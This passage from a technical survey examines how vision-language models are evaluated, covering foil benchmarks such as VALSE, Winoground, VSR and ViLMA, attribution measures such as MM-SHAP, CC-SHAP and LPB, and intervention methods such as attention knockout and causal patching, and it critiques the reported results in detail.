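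Zhu and colleagues present 91.4% as the first result above human performance, which they put at 85.5%. However, the human figure is a group score, and GPT-4.1's group score is 16 points lower. People were also tested under harder conditions, seeing one image and one caption at a time and answering whether the two matched. All ten people who judged "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" accepted it for both pictures. Thrush and colleagues expected much higher scores from people who could see the whole item.

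The researchers then used the matchings for further training. In each round, they selected the pairings that scored furthest above the alternative, trained the model on them as if they were correct, and lowered the threshold for the next round. This raised SigLIP-B16's matching score from 67.0% to 72.5%. The method doesn't need the correct answers, but it relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. There is no such guarantee when checking a single caption against a single photograph.

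### Spatial relations

Many of VALSE's relations foils sound odd, so scores on them are weak evidence of spatial understanding. VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning) avoids most of this problem by using ordinary sentences about two objects, such as "The bus is behind the horse", and asking a model whether each is true or false of a photograph. VSR's 65 relations fall into seven categories, such as adjacency and orientation. In *EViL-Probe*, a collection of existing foil tests, Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2024) ran a text-only version of BERT on both datasets. It chose the true sentence 69% of the time on VALSE's relations and 50% on VSR.

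VSR scores are correspondingly low. In Bugliarello and colleagues' comparison, ALBEF reached 57% to 58%, BLIP-2 61.5% and the larger X-VLM 64.3%. LXMERT scored 67.9% after training on half of VSR's training data. X-VLM scored about ten points higher on VALSE's relations, but the wording is only one possible reason for the gap. Another is that VSR tests one sentence at a time against a fixed threshold, and mPLUG-Owl3 also did much worse on VALSE's relations when tested that way.

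*What's Up* (Kamath and colleagues, 2023) also controls the scene. Its photographs show the same objects in different positions, such as a dog under a table and a dog on top of it, and the model chooses among captions that differ only in the preposition. The model therefore can't rely on how the objects are usually arranged. Zhu and colleagues also used this kind of test to evaluate their further training, and they report relative gains of up to 85.7%. A score can rise by that much only if it starts below 54%, so at least one of their models made many errors before this training.

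### Rewording that should make no difference

All of these tests reward a model for noticing a change. A model should also ignore changes that leave the meaning as it was, and this is what Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, added. For captions of 40,000 COCO images, Lee generated paraphrases, some of them as simple as putting "a photo of" in front, and false versions with a different object, colour or number. The invariance error is the average change in the matching score when a paraphrase c′ replaces the caption c:

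E = mean of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|

The other measures are the average drop in score when a false version replaces the caption, and the share of comparisons in which the original caption scores higher.

| | CLIP ViT-B/16 | EVA02-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, paraphrase | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Average drop, wrong object | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Average drop, wrong colour | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Average drop, wrong number | 0.004 | 0.010 |
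| Original preferred to wrong object | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Original preferred to wrong colour | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| Original preferred to wrong number | 66.5% | 76.5% |

CLIP's preferences agree well with its results on VALSE, which were also much better on nouns than on counting. On average, a harmless paraphrase changes CLIP's score twice as much as a wrong number lowers it.

Suppose a model gives the caption "two dogs on a sofa" a score of 0.300, the foil "three dogs on a sofa" 0.296 and the paraphrase "a sofa with two dogs on it" 0.292 (these scores are invented). The model passes the foil test because the caption outscores the foil. With the paraphrase as the caption, it would have failed against the same foil and picture, so its success depended on the caption's wording. A model that understands "two" should treat sentences alike when they give the same number and differently when they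 don't. A foil test checks only whether the model distinguishes different numbers. Checking only whether it scores paraphrases alike would also be insufficient, since a model that gave every sentence the same score would pass.

Lee also paraphrased the false captions and compared them with the original ones. CLIP then preferred the true caption in 74.7% of cases, down from 86.6% without the paraphrase, so its success depended partly on the two sentences having the same form. EVA02-CLIP, a later model of the same type, stayed at about 90%, so the instability is not inherent in models that encode image and text separately.

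Lee's results for SigLIP are hard to believe. The base version scored the true caption above the false one only 47% of the time, even when the false one named the wrong object. But SigLIP-B16 matched 88% of the items correctly in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with ColorSwap, where two captions exchange their colours and guessing gives 50%. A model that can do that should be able to tell a dog from a cat. An error in how Lee's experiment fed text to SigLIP is therefore more likely than Lee's explanation, which is that SigLIP's training objective scores each image-caption pair separately.

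Bexte and colleagues tested stability with yes-or-no decisions. Their collection includes "positive probes", where both sentences are true of the image, such as "A car smashed into a tree" and "A vehicle smashed into a tree". ALBEF and BLIP each judged both sentences correctly in 29% of the ordinary foil pairs. In the positive probes, BLIP accepted both sentences 65% of the time and ALBEF 41%. BLIP's higher score may partly reflect a general tendency to accept sentences rather than greater robustness, since it also accepted 63% of the sentences in the foil pairs, half of which were false, while ALBEF accepted 48%. VILLA, an older model, had the best result on positive probes (75%) and one of the worst on foils (24%) because it accepted most sentences of either kind.

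### Video and proficiency tests

Kesen and colleagues' *ViLMA* pairs each main test with an easier proficiency test, and its combined score counts an item only if the model passes both. One video shows a person lifting weights, with the caption "Someone lifts weights exactly two times" and a foil that says five. A model that cannot recognise weightlifting cannot count the repetitions, so the proficiency test for counting checks whether it recognises the action. The foil in that test would replace the verb, for instance with "drops", and leave out the number.

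| Accuracy (%) | Proficiency | Main test | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Counting: CLIP4Clip | 91.2 | 52.3 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Spatial relations: BLIP-2 | 91.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 | 78.3 |
| Spatial relations: OPT, text only | 59.0 | 84.7 | 55.7 | 50.0 |
| Rare actions: CLIP | 92.7 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| Rare actions: GPT-2, text only | 58.4 | 25.9 | 17.7 | 15.1 |

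The combined score can never be higher than either of the two separate scores, and it falls below them even for a model that is good at both tests. The last column multiplies the separate scores, which gives the combined score to expect if success on one test were independent of success on the other. The combined scores of CLIP4Clip, BLIP-2 and CLIP are within about a point of that product, so the drop from the main score to the combined one shows very little by itself, although Kesen and colleagues regard it as a sign that many correct answers were accidental. CLIP4Clip's weakness at counting is already obvious from its main score, which is close to chance.

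The items on which a model fails the proficiency test are more informative. BLIP-2 failed it on 8.9% of the spatial items, about 35 videos, but still chose the right relation in roughly three quarters of them, apparently without identifying the object. The text-only OPT scored 84.7% on the same main test, so the wording alone would have been enough to answer correctly. The proficiency tests also have biases. In the test on changes of state, such as folding a sheet of paper, GPT-2 passed the proficiency part on only 18.0% of items because the foils contained more common words than the captions. A vision-language model might fail there for the same reason.

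The best evidence of grounding in *ViLMA* comes from rare actions. The caption for one video is "Drilling into a phone", and the foil is "Calling on a phone". The foil is more plausible than the caption in these tests, and GPT-2, which reads only text, chose correctly only 25.9% of the time. CLIP scored 93.9%, which it could only do by using the image.

None of the 12 video models had a higher average combined score than CLIP or BLIP-2, which are image models. Most of the video models were close to chance on counting actions. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, but the *VidNum* results show that models in 2026 still have difficulty with quantities in videos.

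### Whether tests of one skill rank models alike

In *EViL-Probe*, Bexte and colleagues sorted 55 datasets with 1.5 million pairs of sentences into 18 categories, such as nouns, verbs, numbers and spatial relations, and tested seven matching models. These categories seem well suited to checking whether different tests of one skill agree, but the paper reports the models' results only as averages for each category, which hide any disagreement within it.

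Their text-only results do show how much tests with the same label can differ. BERT chose the true sentence in 84% of the spatial items from VL-CheckList, 69% of VALSE's, 59% of ARO's and 50% of VSR's. For verbs, its accuracy ranged from 50% on SVO-Probes to 89% on one part of VL-CheckList. A model could rank high on some of these tests mainly by choosing the likelier sentence.

The ranking also depends on the measure. LXMERT was the worst of the seven models by the share of pairs in which the true sentence scored higher, with 56%. But on spatial relations it had the highest share of pairs with both sentences judged correctly, 24%, while the others had 4% to 8%. Guessing gives 25% on this measure, so LXMERT led because its answers were close to random and the other models tended to label both sentences true or both false.

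Sorting the datasets was difficult. Bexte and colleagues put VALSE's coreference items under negation because they found questions, such as "is this a color photo?", that have nothing to do with the preceding sentence. When they removed that sentence and kept only the question and answer, the models did about as well as before, and often better. This supports the suspicion that the items don't require coreference, but the models were already near chance on them, so their scores had little room to fall. Repeating the experiment with mPLUG-Owl3, which does well on these items, would settle whether they require coreference. The collection also includes VALSE candidates that the annotators had rejected.

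The table uses individual scores from Bugliarello and colleagues to compare three VALSE instruments more directly with tests of a similar skill. The Winoground column gives the text score, which, like VALSE, measures whether a model picks the right caption.

| Accuracy (%) | VALSE actant swap | Winoground text | VALSE relations | VSR | VALSE action replacement | SVO-Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
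| CLIP | 68.6 | 30.7 | 64.3 | – | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| ALBEF, 4M | 58.4 | 29.2 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 73.6 | 87.6 |
| X-VLM, 4M | 65.0 | 44.0 | 74.8 | 63.0 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
| ALBEF, 14M | 60.5 | 32.5 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 88.6 |
| PEVL, 14M | 59.4 | 33.2 | 67.9 | 57.5 | 73.5 | 86.2 |
| BLIP, 129M | 59.0 | 35.5 | 66.2 | 46.9 | 75.2 | – |

(BLIP's SVO-Probes score is left out because it is probably an error.)

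The tests largely agree on ALBEF and the models closely related to it. X-VLM is first or nearly first in every column, BLIP is last on both tests of spatial relations, and the two columns on actions rank ALBEF, X-VLM and PEVL in almost the same order. Most of the remaining differences are too small to rank the models. The tests agree more than the weak correlations during training would suggest, though this may only mean that X-VLM is a better model overall.

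CLIP, which has a different design, doesn't follow this pattern. It has the highest score on VALSE's actant swap, which tests word order, but the second lowest on Winoground. It also beats the smaller ALBEF on action replacement but trails it by six points on SVO-Probes. In both cases CLIP compares better with other models on the VALSE test, where the wording can help, than on the other test, where it can't. Winoground's unusual pictures may also contribute to the difference, and the versions of CLIP tested may differ. Still, which of two models with different designs scores higher can depend on the test.

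## Measuring how much text and image each contribute

Accuracy on a foil test is only indirect evidence of whether a model uses the text, the image or both. A common way to look more closely is to take one input away and see how far accuracy falls:

importance of the image = accuracy with image and text − accuracy with text alone

Parcalabescu and Frank describe two cases in which this calculation fails. In the first, a model misreads the image and answers wrongly. Without the image it will probably be wrong again, so the difference is 0 − 0 = 0, even though the image affected the answer. In the second, a picture of a dog is paired with a sentence about a cat, and the model correctly reports a mismatch. A blank image doesn't match the sentence either, so the answer stays correct and the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. Half of the image-sentence pairs in a foil test are mismatches like this one.

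MM-SHAP is an alternative to accuracy-based tests. It measures how much each word and each part of the image changes the model's output, whether or not the answer is right.

### Shapley values

MM-SHAP builds on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In MM-SHAP, the players are pieces of the input, and the winnings are the model's output, such as its image-text matching score.

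Suppose an input has one word and one image patch, and the matching score is 0.50 with both hidden, 0.60 with only the word, 0.50 with only the patch and 0.90 with both. If the tester reveals the word first, the word adds 0.10 and the patch then adds 0.30. If the tester reveals the patch first, the patch adds nothing and the word then adds 0.40. A piece's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders, which is 0.25 for the word and 0.15 for the patch. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.40.

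For *n* pieces, the value of piece *j* is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of pieces that excludes *j*, and v(S) is the output when the model sees only the pieces in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those pieces come before *j*. A negative value means that the piece lowers the output. (The formula printed in *MM-SHAP* lacks a factor of 1/n, but this makes no difference to the percentages below.)

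An input of 40 pieces has about a trillion subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank run the model on a random sample of them. For an input of n pieces, they sample 2n + 1 subsets, or 81 here. They hide a word by replacing it with a mask symbol and a patch by turning it black.

### The textual share

MM-SHAP adds up the absolute values of the text pieces (Φ_T) and of the image pieces (Φ_I). The textual share, or T-SHAP, is the text's proportion of the total:

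T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

If three words have values of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15 and two image patches have values of 0.10 each, the text total is 0.40 and the image total is 0.20. The textual share is then 0.40/0.60, or 67%.

Parcalabescu and Frank calculated this for CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF, each with different further training. The table gives averages for true captions, except in the last column, where the captions come from other images. The VALSE figures include the noun foils.

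| Textual share (%) | VALSE, average | VALSE, lowest to highest instrument | COCO, true captions | COCO, random captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 | 44.7–52.6 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| LXMERT | 41.9 | 36.1–51.7 | 35.5 | 62.8 |
| ALBEF, COCO retrieval | 60.9 | 56.7–64.1 | 63.4 | 54.3 |
| ALBEF, Flickr retrieval | 60.6 | 58.9–63.5 | 61.1 | 56.6 |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 56.0 | 53.3–58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
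| ALBEF, question answering | 62.4 | 59.3–64.6 | 64.1 | 62.8 |

They conclude that CLIP is balanced, LXMERT leans towards the image and ALBEF leans towards the text. With random captions, however, LXMERT's text share rises to 62.8%, higher than that of three of the four ALBEF models. So which model appears to rely more on text depends on whether the caption fits the image.

On VALSE, the shares for captions and foils are almost equal. The main exception is the noun foils, where LXMERT's share is 36.1% for captions and 45.0% for foils. LXMERT is much better at detecting noun foils than most others, so its share may change when it detects a mismatch.

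The textual share is almost uncorrelated with accuracy across items. For most models and instruments, the correlation is about 0.02, and it rarely reaches 0.12. LXMERT's pairwise accuracy is 27 points lower on adversarial counting than on small-number counting, but its textual share is only 0.9 points lower (46.4% versus 47.3%).

Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength, since the measure should describe what a model uses whether or not the model succeeds. That is reasonable if LXMERT applies the same strategy to both instruments, including a preference for small numbers, but then the share can't be used to detect that preference. The share also doesn't reflect how easily a foil can be spotted from its wording alone. Spatial relations have some of VALSE's most implausible foils, yet LXMERT's textual share on them is only 36.6%.

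The share also doesn't show how large the effects are. If all five values in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the result would still be 67%. The ALBEF model trained on question answering rejects every VALSE caption, and Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that MM-SHAP still gives a meaningful share for this model. However, the share can look ordinary even when neither input has much influence on the output.

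### Two conflicting studies from 2021

Earlier work had disagreed about which input matters more. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, replaced either the image or the question with one from a randomly chosen item and measured the drop in accuracy. LXMERT's results on VQA were:

| LXMERT accuracy (%) | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image and question | 69.0 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 60.9 |
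| Random image | 36.5 | 64.6 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Random question | 27.4 | 63.8 | 13.0 | 3.5 |

Accuracy fell by 32.5 points with a random image and by 41.6 with a random question. The larger drop doesn't necessarily show that the question matters more, because almost all of the difference comes from the "other" questions, where the wrong question gives the model no information about whether the answer should be a colour or an animal. Parcalabescu and Frank similarly object that deleting an input reveals more about the task than about the model. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that random replacement creates a new dataset with different statistics, in which opposing effects can cancel out.

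Stella Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Anette Frank, who co-wrote *MM-SHAP*, is a different researcher.) They hid a phrase in a caption and had five models, including LXMERT and ViLBERT, predict it. Removing the image made the predictions up to 25% worse. They then hid an object in the image and had the models predict its category. Removing the whole caption increased the error by only 1% to 10%, and LXMERT was the least affected.

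The models had learned the second task from an object detector's labels. On a set of images with human labels, the detector's top prediction was right only 38% of the time. Frank and colleagues suspect that such noisy labels did little to train the models to use the caption. LXMERT also has five layers that process only the image, which may be enough to predict a hidden object from its surroundings.

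Parcalabescu and Frank side with this study on LXMERT, citing its textual share of 41.9% on VALSE. However, Gat and colleagues tested question answering, where Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure gives LXMERT a textual share of 51.5% on the VQA dataset and 57.8% on GQA.

The 2021 studies don't really contradict each other. Frank and colleagues measured how much each input helps to predict missing parts of the other, with the rest of the sentence or image still visible. They also used a version of LXMERT with different training data. A model can depend heavily on the question in question answering and still use the image more when predicting missing caption words than it uses the caption when predicting missing parts of the image.

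### Generative models and their explanations

Generative models usually produce more than one word or word piece. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore calculated Shapley values for each piece of the output, scaled them so that their absolute values added up to one, and averaged them across pieces. They applied this to the four generative models they had run on VALSE, using 100 random items per instrument. Besides answers, they analysed the reasoning the models wrote before answering and the explanations the models gave afterwards.

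They also measured whether a model's answer and its explanation depend on the same inputs. This measure, CC-SHAP, is the cosine similarity between the inputs' signed contributions to the answer and their signed contributions to the explanation. It is 1 if the contributions have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if two inputs contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the answer but 0.2 and 0.8 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.47.

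| | Textual share, answer (%) | Textual share, later explanation (%) | Textual share, earlier reasoning (%) | CC-SHAP, VALSE | CC-SHAP, VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 88 | 71 | 64 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 96 | 85 | 75 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 91 | 87 | 84 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 87 | 85 | 84 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

(The textual shares are VALSE averages, and both CC-SHAP columns compare the answer with the later explanation.)

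By this measure, all four models rely mostly on text for their answers and use the image somewhat more for their explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this inconsistent, because it is unclear why a model would need the image to explain a decision it made largely without it. mPLUG-Owl3 has the smallest change in textual share between answers and explanations, and the highest CC-SHAP.

The negative scores are so close to zero that the contributions look unrelated rather than opposed. These scores are weak evidence that the explanations misrepresent how the models decided, because the answer on VALSE is the letter A or B, and the words that lead a model to produce a letter may differ from those that help it describe a scene. On VQA, where the answer is a word or phrase, three of the four models score much higher.

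Tests that alter the model's reasoning work less well on VQA. One replaces the reasoning with filler and counts the model as consistent if its answer changes. Another paraphrases the reasoning and counts the model as consistent if its answer stays the same. The three LLaVA-type models scored 100% on the first and 0% on the second, as they would if the tests treated every change of wording as a new answer.

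The high textual shares need similar caution, because the prompt counts as text. Without the prompt's instructions, a model would hardly ever reply with a single letter, so the textual share includes the instructions' effect on the format of the answer as well as its content. CLIP and LXMERT receive one sentence and no instructions, so comparing their shares with the generative models' 87% to 96% is not a fair way to judge how much each model uses images.

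Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, report that studies of this kind usually find a preference for language. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, applied MM-SHAP to models that answer questions about music and found that the task can have a large effect on this preference. The sound contributed 23% when Qwen-Audio chose among written options and about 73% when it described a clip. (The paper prints "0.73%", but it gives its other shares as proportions.) Removing a solved example from the multiple-choice prompt only lowered the share to 21%, so the amount of text mattered less than the task. The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the vision-language models' high textual shares, though, because the shares were just as high on VQA, at 85% to 97%.

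### What the percentage depends on

Parcalabescu and Frank compare their results with a 50% baseline, because they expect text and image to contribute equally on average when a model judges whether the two match. They don't claim that every good model must be balanced, and the textual share can differ even when models link the same word to the same animal. Suppose a matching score rises from 0 to 1 only when the input includes the word "cat" and the model recognises the cat, which covers four image patches. If recognition requires all four patches, the word and each patch get 0.20, so the textual share is 20%. If any one patch is enough, the word gets 0.80 and the patches share the remaining 0.20, so the textual share is 80%.

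A contribution of 50% each from text and image doesn't prove grounding either. A model could raise its score by equal amounts for a plausible sentence and a sharp photograph without ever relating the sentence to the photograph.

The less balanced of the two music models was also the more accurate. Qwen-Audio answered 47% of the questions correctly with an audio share of 21%, while MU-LLaMA answered 32% correctly with an audio share of 47%. Qwen-Audio answered one question about a sound effect with a bell, and the audio's positive contributions to the word "bell" often fell where the bell rings. MU-LLaMA's contributions were more spread out. Morais and Fuentes identified only 13 questions about single sounds, but the contrast suggests that where the contributions fall can be more informative than their total.

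Absolute values don't show whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. In the earlier example, changing a word's contribution from 0.15 to −0.15 leaves the text share at 67%, even though the text now raises the score by only 0.10 overall, half as much as the image.

Absolute values also make sampling errors matter more. Errors of 0.02 and −0.02 cancel when averaged, but their absolute values average 0.02, so an irrelevant word or patch will seem to contribute something. If words and patches are equally numerous and have similar errors, these errors pull the share towards 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the errors average out over a dataset, but that works only for signed values.

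The number of patches is another arbitrary choice. Parcalabescu and Frank divide the image into roughly as many patches as there are text pieces, usually 16 for matching models and 36 for generative ones. Smaller patches can reveal effects that cancel within a larger one. If a patch contributing 0.10 splits into parts contributing 0.25 and −0.15, the image total in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the textual share drops from 67% to 44%.

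Finally, a photograph with black squares is unlike most of what a model has seen in training. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of hiding parts of Qwen3-VL-4B's input, on 100 questions about whether an object is in a picture. With the whole image hidden, the output should be the same as without an image. Blocking the model's attention to the image came closest to this. Black, grey or blurred images left the output seven to nine times further from the no-image output, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

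The choice also changed their own average contribution score, from −0.33 with blocked attention to −0.61 with the most extreme alternative, but the ranking of the questions hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.95 or more. If MM-SHAP behaves similarly, it is safer for comparing items than for deciding whether a model is above or below 50%.

### Recovering direction and joint effects

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues designed their score, LPB (language prior bias), to keep the direction that MM-SHAP discards. They first record the model's answer probabilities without the image, p_text. The value of a set S of visible pieces is how much closer it brings the model to that text-only answer:

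v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

Here p_S gives the answer probabilities when the model sees only S, and p_∅ gives them when it sees none of the pieces. The instructions stay visible throughout and get no credit. A piece with a positive Shapley value pulls the model towards its text-only answer, and one with a negative value pulls it away. With φ̄_T and φ̄_I as the average values of the text and image pieces,

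LPB = φ̄_T − [ ln(1 + exp(−φ̄_I)) − ln 2 ]

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues chose this form to give credit only when the image moves the model away from the text-only answer. However, small negative and positive image averages of the same size change LPB by almost the same amount. An average of −0.1 lowers LPB by 0.051, and one of 0.1 raises it by 0.049.

They tested nine models on VLind-Bench-LP, which pairs images that defy common sense with statements to judge true or false. The models were right 96% of the time in the tenth of cases with the lowest LPB, and 15% of the time in the tenth with the highest. The benchmark makes this connection almost automatic, because the answers models give from the text alone are usually wrong, so a model that stays close to them will usually be wrong too. This makes the contrast with MM-SHAP, which had a near-zero correlation with accuracy, less impressive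 than it looks. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, a wrong answer from Qwen3-VL-8B had a higher LPB than a right one in only about 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. They also shrank the images for nearly all the models to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, which may have made the models depend more on text.

Adding LPB to the training objective raised accuracy on the same benchmark by an average of 4.5 points over ordinary training, with gains in seven of eight models. The same objection applies, since a model can gain on that benchmark just by moving away from its text-only answer.

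Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues warn against treating every high score as a fault. A model should rely on text for a question such as what colour people associate with stop signs. On VALSE, the score would be most informative for items whose wording favours the foil, such as the spatial relations items where GPT-1 picks the foil.

LPB still divides joint effects between text and image. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, separate them. They split the information that the two inputs carry about a model's answer into four parts:

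I(image, text; answer) = R + U_image + U_text + S

R is information that either input provides on its own, each U term is information that only one input provides, and S, the synergy, is information available only from the two combined. In an ideal foil test, half the sentences are true and the wording doesn't indicate which ones. The information needed to judge a single sentence is then entirely synergy, because neither the image nor the sentence alone predicts the right answer, but together they determine it.

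Xiu and colleagues estimated these quantities for 26 generative models by replacing one input at a time with random noise. Synergy was high on MMBench, a general test, and on POPE, which asks whether objects are present, much like VALSE's existence piece. Synergy was lower on a medical test and on Reefknot, a test for invented details, where text alone provided more of the information. The image alone provided little information on any of the four tests. Models whose answers seem to come mostly from text may therefore still depend on combining the text with the image.

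The estimates require a fixed set of answers and apply to whole datasets, so they cannot show which foils a model grounds. In their main analysis, Xiu and colleagues also average each image's vectors, which may lose details such as where objects are. Because they analyse the model's own answers without checking whether they are correct, a model that always confused "left" with "right" would also show high synergy.

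## Interventions inside the model

MM-SHAP estimates how much the text and the image each contribute to a model's output, but not which parts of the model carry the image's influence to the answer. An intervention keeps the text and image the same and cuts or alters something inside the model, such as the connection that carries information from the image to the words of an answer option. If the model then switches from the caption to the foil, its choice depended on that connection.

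### Attention knockout

In a generative model, the image patches and the words form one sequence, and each layer updates their vectors through attention to earlier positions. Attention knockout removes some of these connections:

1. Choose the positions that should stop receiving information, such as the words of option A, and the positions to hide from them, such as all the image patches.
2. In every layer, set the attention scores between the two groups to minus infinity before converting the scores into weights.
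3. Run the model again on the same input.
4. Compare log P(caption) − log P(foil) with its value in the unaltered run.

Suppose a word's attention scores are 2 for an image patch and 1 and 0 for two earlier words. The weights are proportional to e², e¹ and e⁰, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Setting the patch's score to minus infinity changes the weights to 0%, 73% and 27%. The patch can then no longer affect the word directly, but it can still affect it indirectly if the representation of one of the earlier words already contains information from the patch.

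### Captions and foils about videos

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a foil test. They used 4,800 Italian caption-foil pairs for 100 videos from the MAIA benchmark, divided equally into spatial, causal and temporal items. In one causal item, for example, a girl is upset because of a cockroach (caption) or a loud noise (foil). Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B received 16 frames of each video, an instruction to choose the correct description, and the two sentences as options A and B. They then inserted each sentence in turn as the model's answer and added up the log-probabilities of its words.

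The last five columns show how many percentage points accuracy changed when they hid the video from one part of the text.

| | Text only (%) | With video (%) | Instruction | Option A | Option B | All user text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | 54 | 67 | +0.1 | −5.0 | −2.6 | −11.8 | −0.4 |
| Spatial, LLaVA | 55 | 68 | −0.6 | −7.9 | −6.5 | −10.6 | −1.4 |
| Causal, Qwen | 62 | 81 | −0.8 | −7.9 | −4.9 | −15.5 | +0.3 |
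| Causal, LLaVA | 66 | 81 | −0.3 | −8.8 | −8.5 | −12.6 | +0.2 |
| Temporal, Qwen | 39 | 43 | −1.5 | −6.5 | −4.5 | −5.1 | −0.7 |
| Temporal, LLaVA | 38 | 44 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −10.6 | −1.0 |

On spatial and causal items, hiding the video from all the user text (the instruction and both options) removed 80% to 90% of the advantage the video gave. The answer words could still attend to the video in that run, so this direct connection contributes little by itself. Hiding the video only from the answer words lowered the score by at most 1.4 points. The models seem to compare each option with the video while they process the options, and use the result when they answer.

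The number of changed choices supports this reading. Hiding the video from all the user text changed Qwen's choice on 26.4% of the spatial items. Because accuracy fell by 11.8 points, about 19% of items must have gone from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. Hiding the video from the answer changed 8.4% of choices, almost equally in both directions, as expected if the knockout merely disturbed some close decisions.

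The spatial items are also better evidence of grounding than VALSE's relations items. Text-only models score 54% to 55% on the spatial items, compared with 75% or more on the relations items. The video-language models must therefore have used the video to reach 67% to 68% on the spatial items, though that is still a modest score for a two-way choice.

To find out which words matter most, Testa and colleagues hid the video from only the nouns, verbs or prepositions in the options, or only from the words that distinguish caption from foil. Nouns consistently had some of the largest effects. In LLaVA, the effect was often larger when the distinguishing words lost access to the video, and verbs mattered more on temporal items than on the others. The effect of nouns may partly reflect their number, since blocking more words removes more connections. The results also describe the log-probabilities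 of the caption and the foil separately, and if both fall by the same amount, the model's choice does not change.

### Why the temporal scores are so low

On temporal items, Qwen scored 77% when it answered with the letter A or B, but 43% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences. LLaVA's score dropped from 73% to 44%. On spatial and causal items, scores from the two methods differed by no more than 3 points.

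Much of the drop comes from particular time words. Qwen strongly preferred the foil's wording on the 523 temporal items whose marker is "while", choosing correctly 12% of the time from the text alone and 13% with the video. Without these items, the scores recalculated from the published figures are 58% for Qwen and 57% for LLaVA. "While" therefore explains why the scores fall below chance, but probably not the whole gap between the two scoring methods. The text-only models also preferred "before" to "after". Qwen was right on 82% of the items with "before" in the caption and 42% of those with "after".

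The temporal knockout results are therefore hard to interpret. Qwen lost more accuracy when the video was hidden from option A than when it was hidden from the entire user text, which includes option A. Testa and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble keeping track of the order of events across frames. That may be true, but the score depends too heavily on a single word to test it well.

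They acknowledge that using only two fairly small models and one way of scoring sentences limits what the study can show. They repeated it with English translations of 200 items of each kind and found the same main pattern, although verbs mattered less on temporal items than in Italian.

### What a model can do and what it normally does

Knockouts can be misleading when a model has a second route to the same answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared knockout with causal patching, which replaces information instead of blocking it. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B with the same question on two images that had different answers, then copied the vectors of the question's words from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to the one for the second image, the model takes its visual information from those words. If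 it stays the same, the model reads the image patches directly.

The model's route depended on the task. With natural images, the model followed the copied word vectors in 91% of cases when asked how two objects were arranged, but in only 3% when asked to name an object. Object recognition therefore normally uses the direct route. Yet blocking that route with a knockout did not reduce recognition accuracy, because the model could get the same information through the words. Blocking the route from the image to the words lowered accuracy by 35 points on spatial relations and only 3 on recognition.

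So a large loss after a knockout shows that the model needed the connection, but a model may use a connection even if removing it causes little loss. In the MAIA experiment, the loss from hiding the video from the user text is good evidence that the model needed that connection. The near-zero loss from hiding the video from the answer is weaker evidence that the model didn't use that one. The conclusion is probably still right for prompts that list both sentences, as MAIA's does, because Salazar and colleagues found that listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted even object recognition towards the route through the words. The results could differ for a foil test that shows one sentence at a time.

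A much larger model, InternVL2-76B, can also describe an image using visual information carried by the words of the request. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked it to describe 80 photographs and compared the objects it mentioned with those in its unaltered descriptions, using the F1 score (1 for identical lists, 0 for no overlap). When the generated words could not attend to the image, F1 was 0.4. The comparison is noisy, with a score of only about 0.8 even when the intervention hardly changed anything, so 0.4 means the model kept a good part of the content. When the words of the request could not attend to the image, F1 was zero and the model no longer wrote meaningful descriptions. This result is harder to interpret, because an intervention that breaks the output altogether may do more than remove visual information.

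### Which attention heads link words to objects

Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and researchers can also patch one head at a time. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of images from SVO-Probes, such as one of a puppy lying on grass and one of a goat lying on grass. The researchers ran the model on the goat image while asking it to choose between "puppy" and "goat", inserted internal vectors from the puppy run, and measured how far the answer moved towards "puppy".

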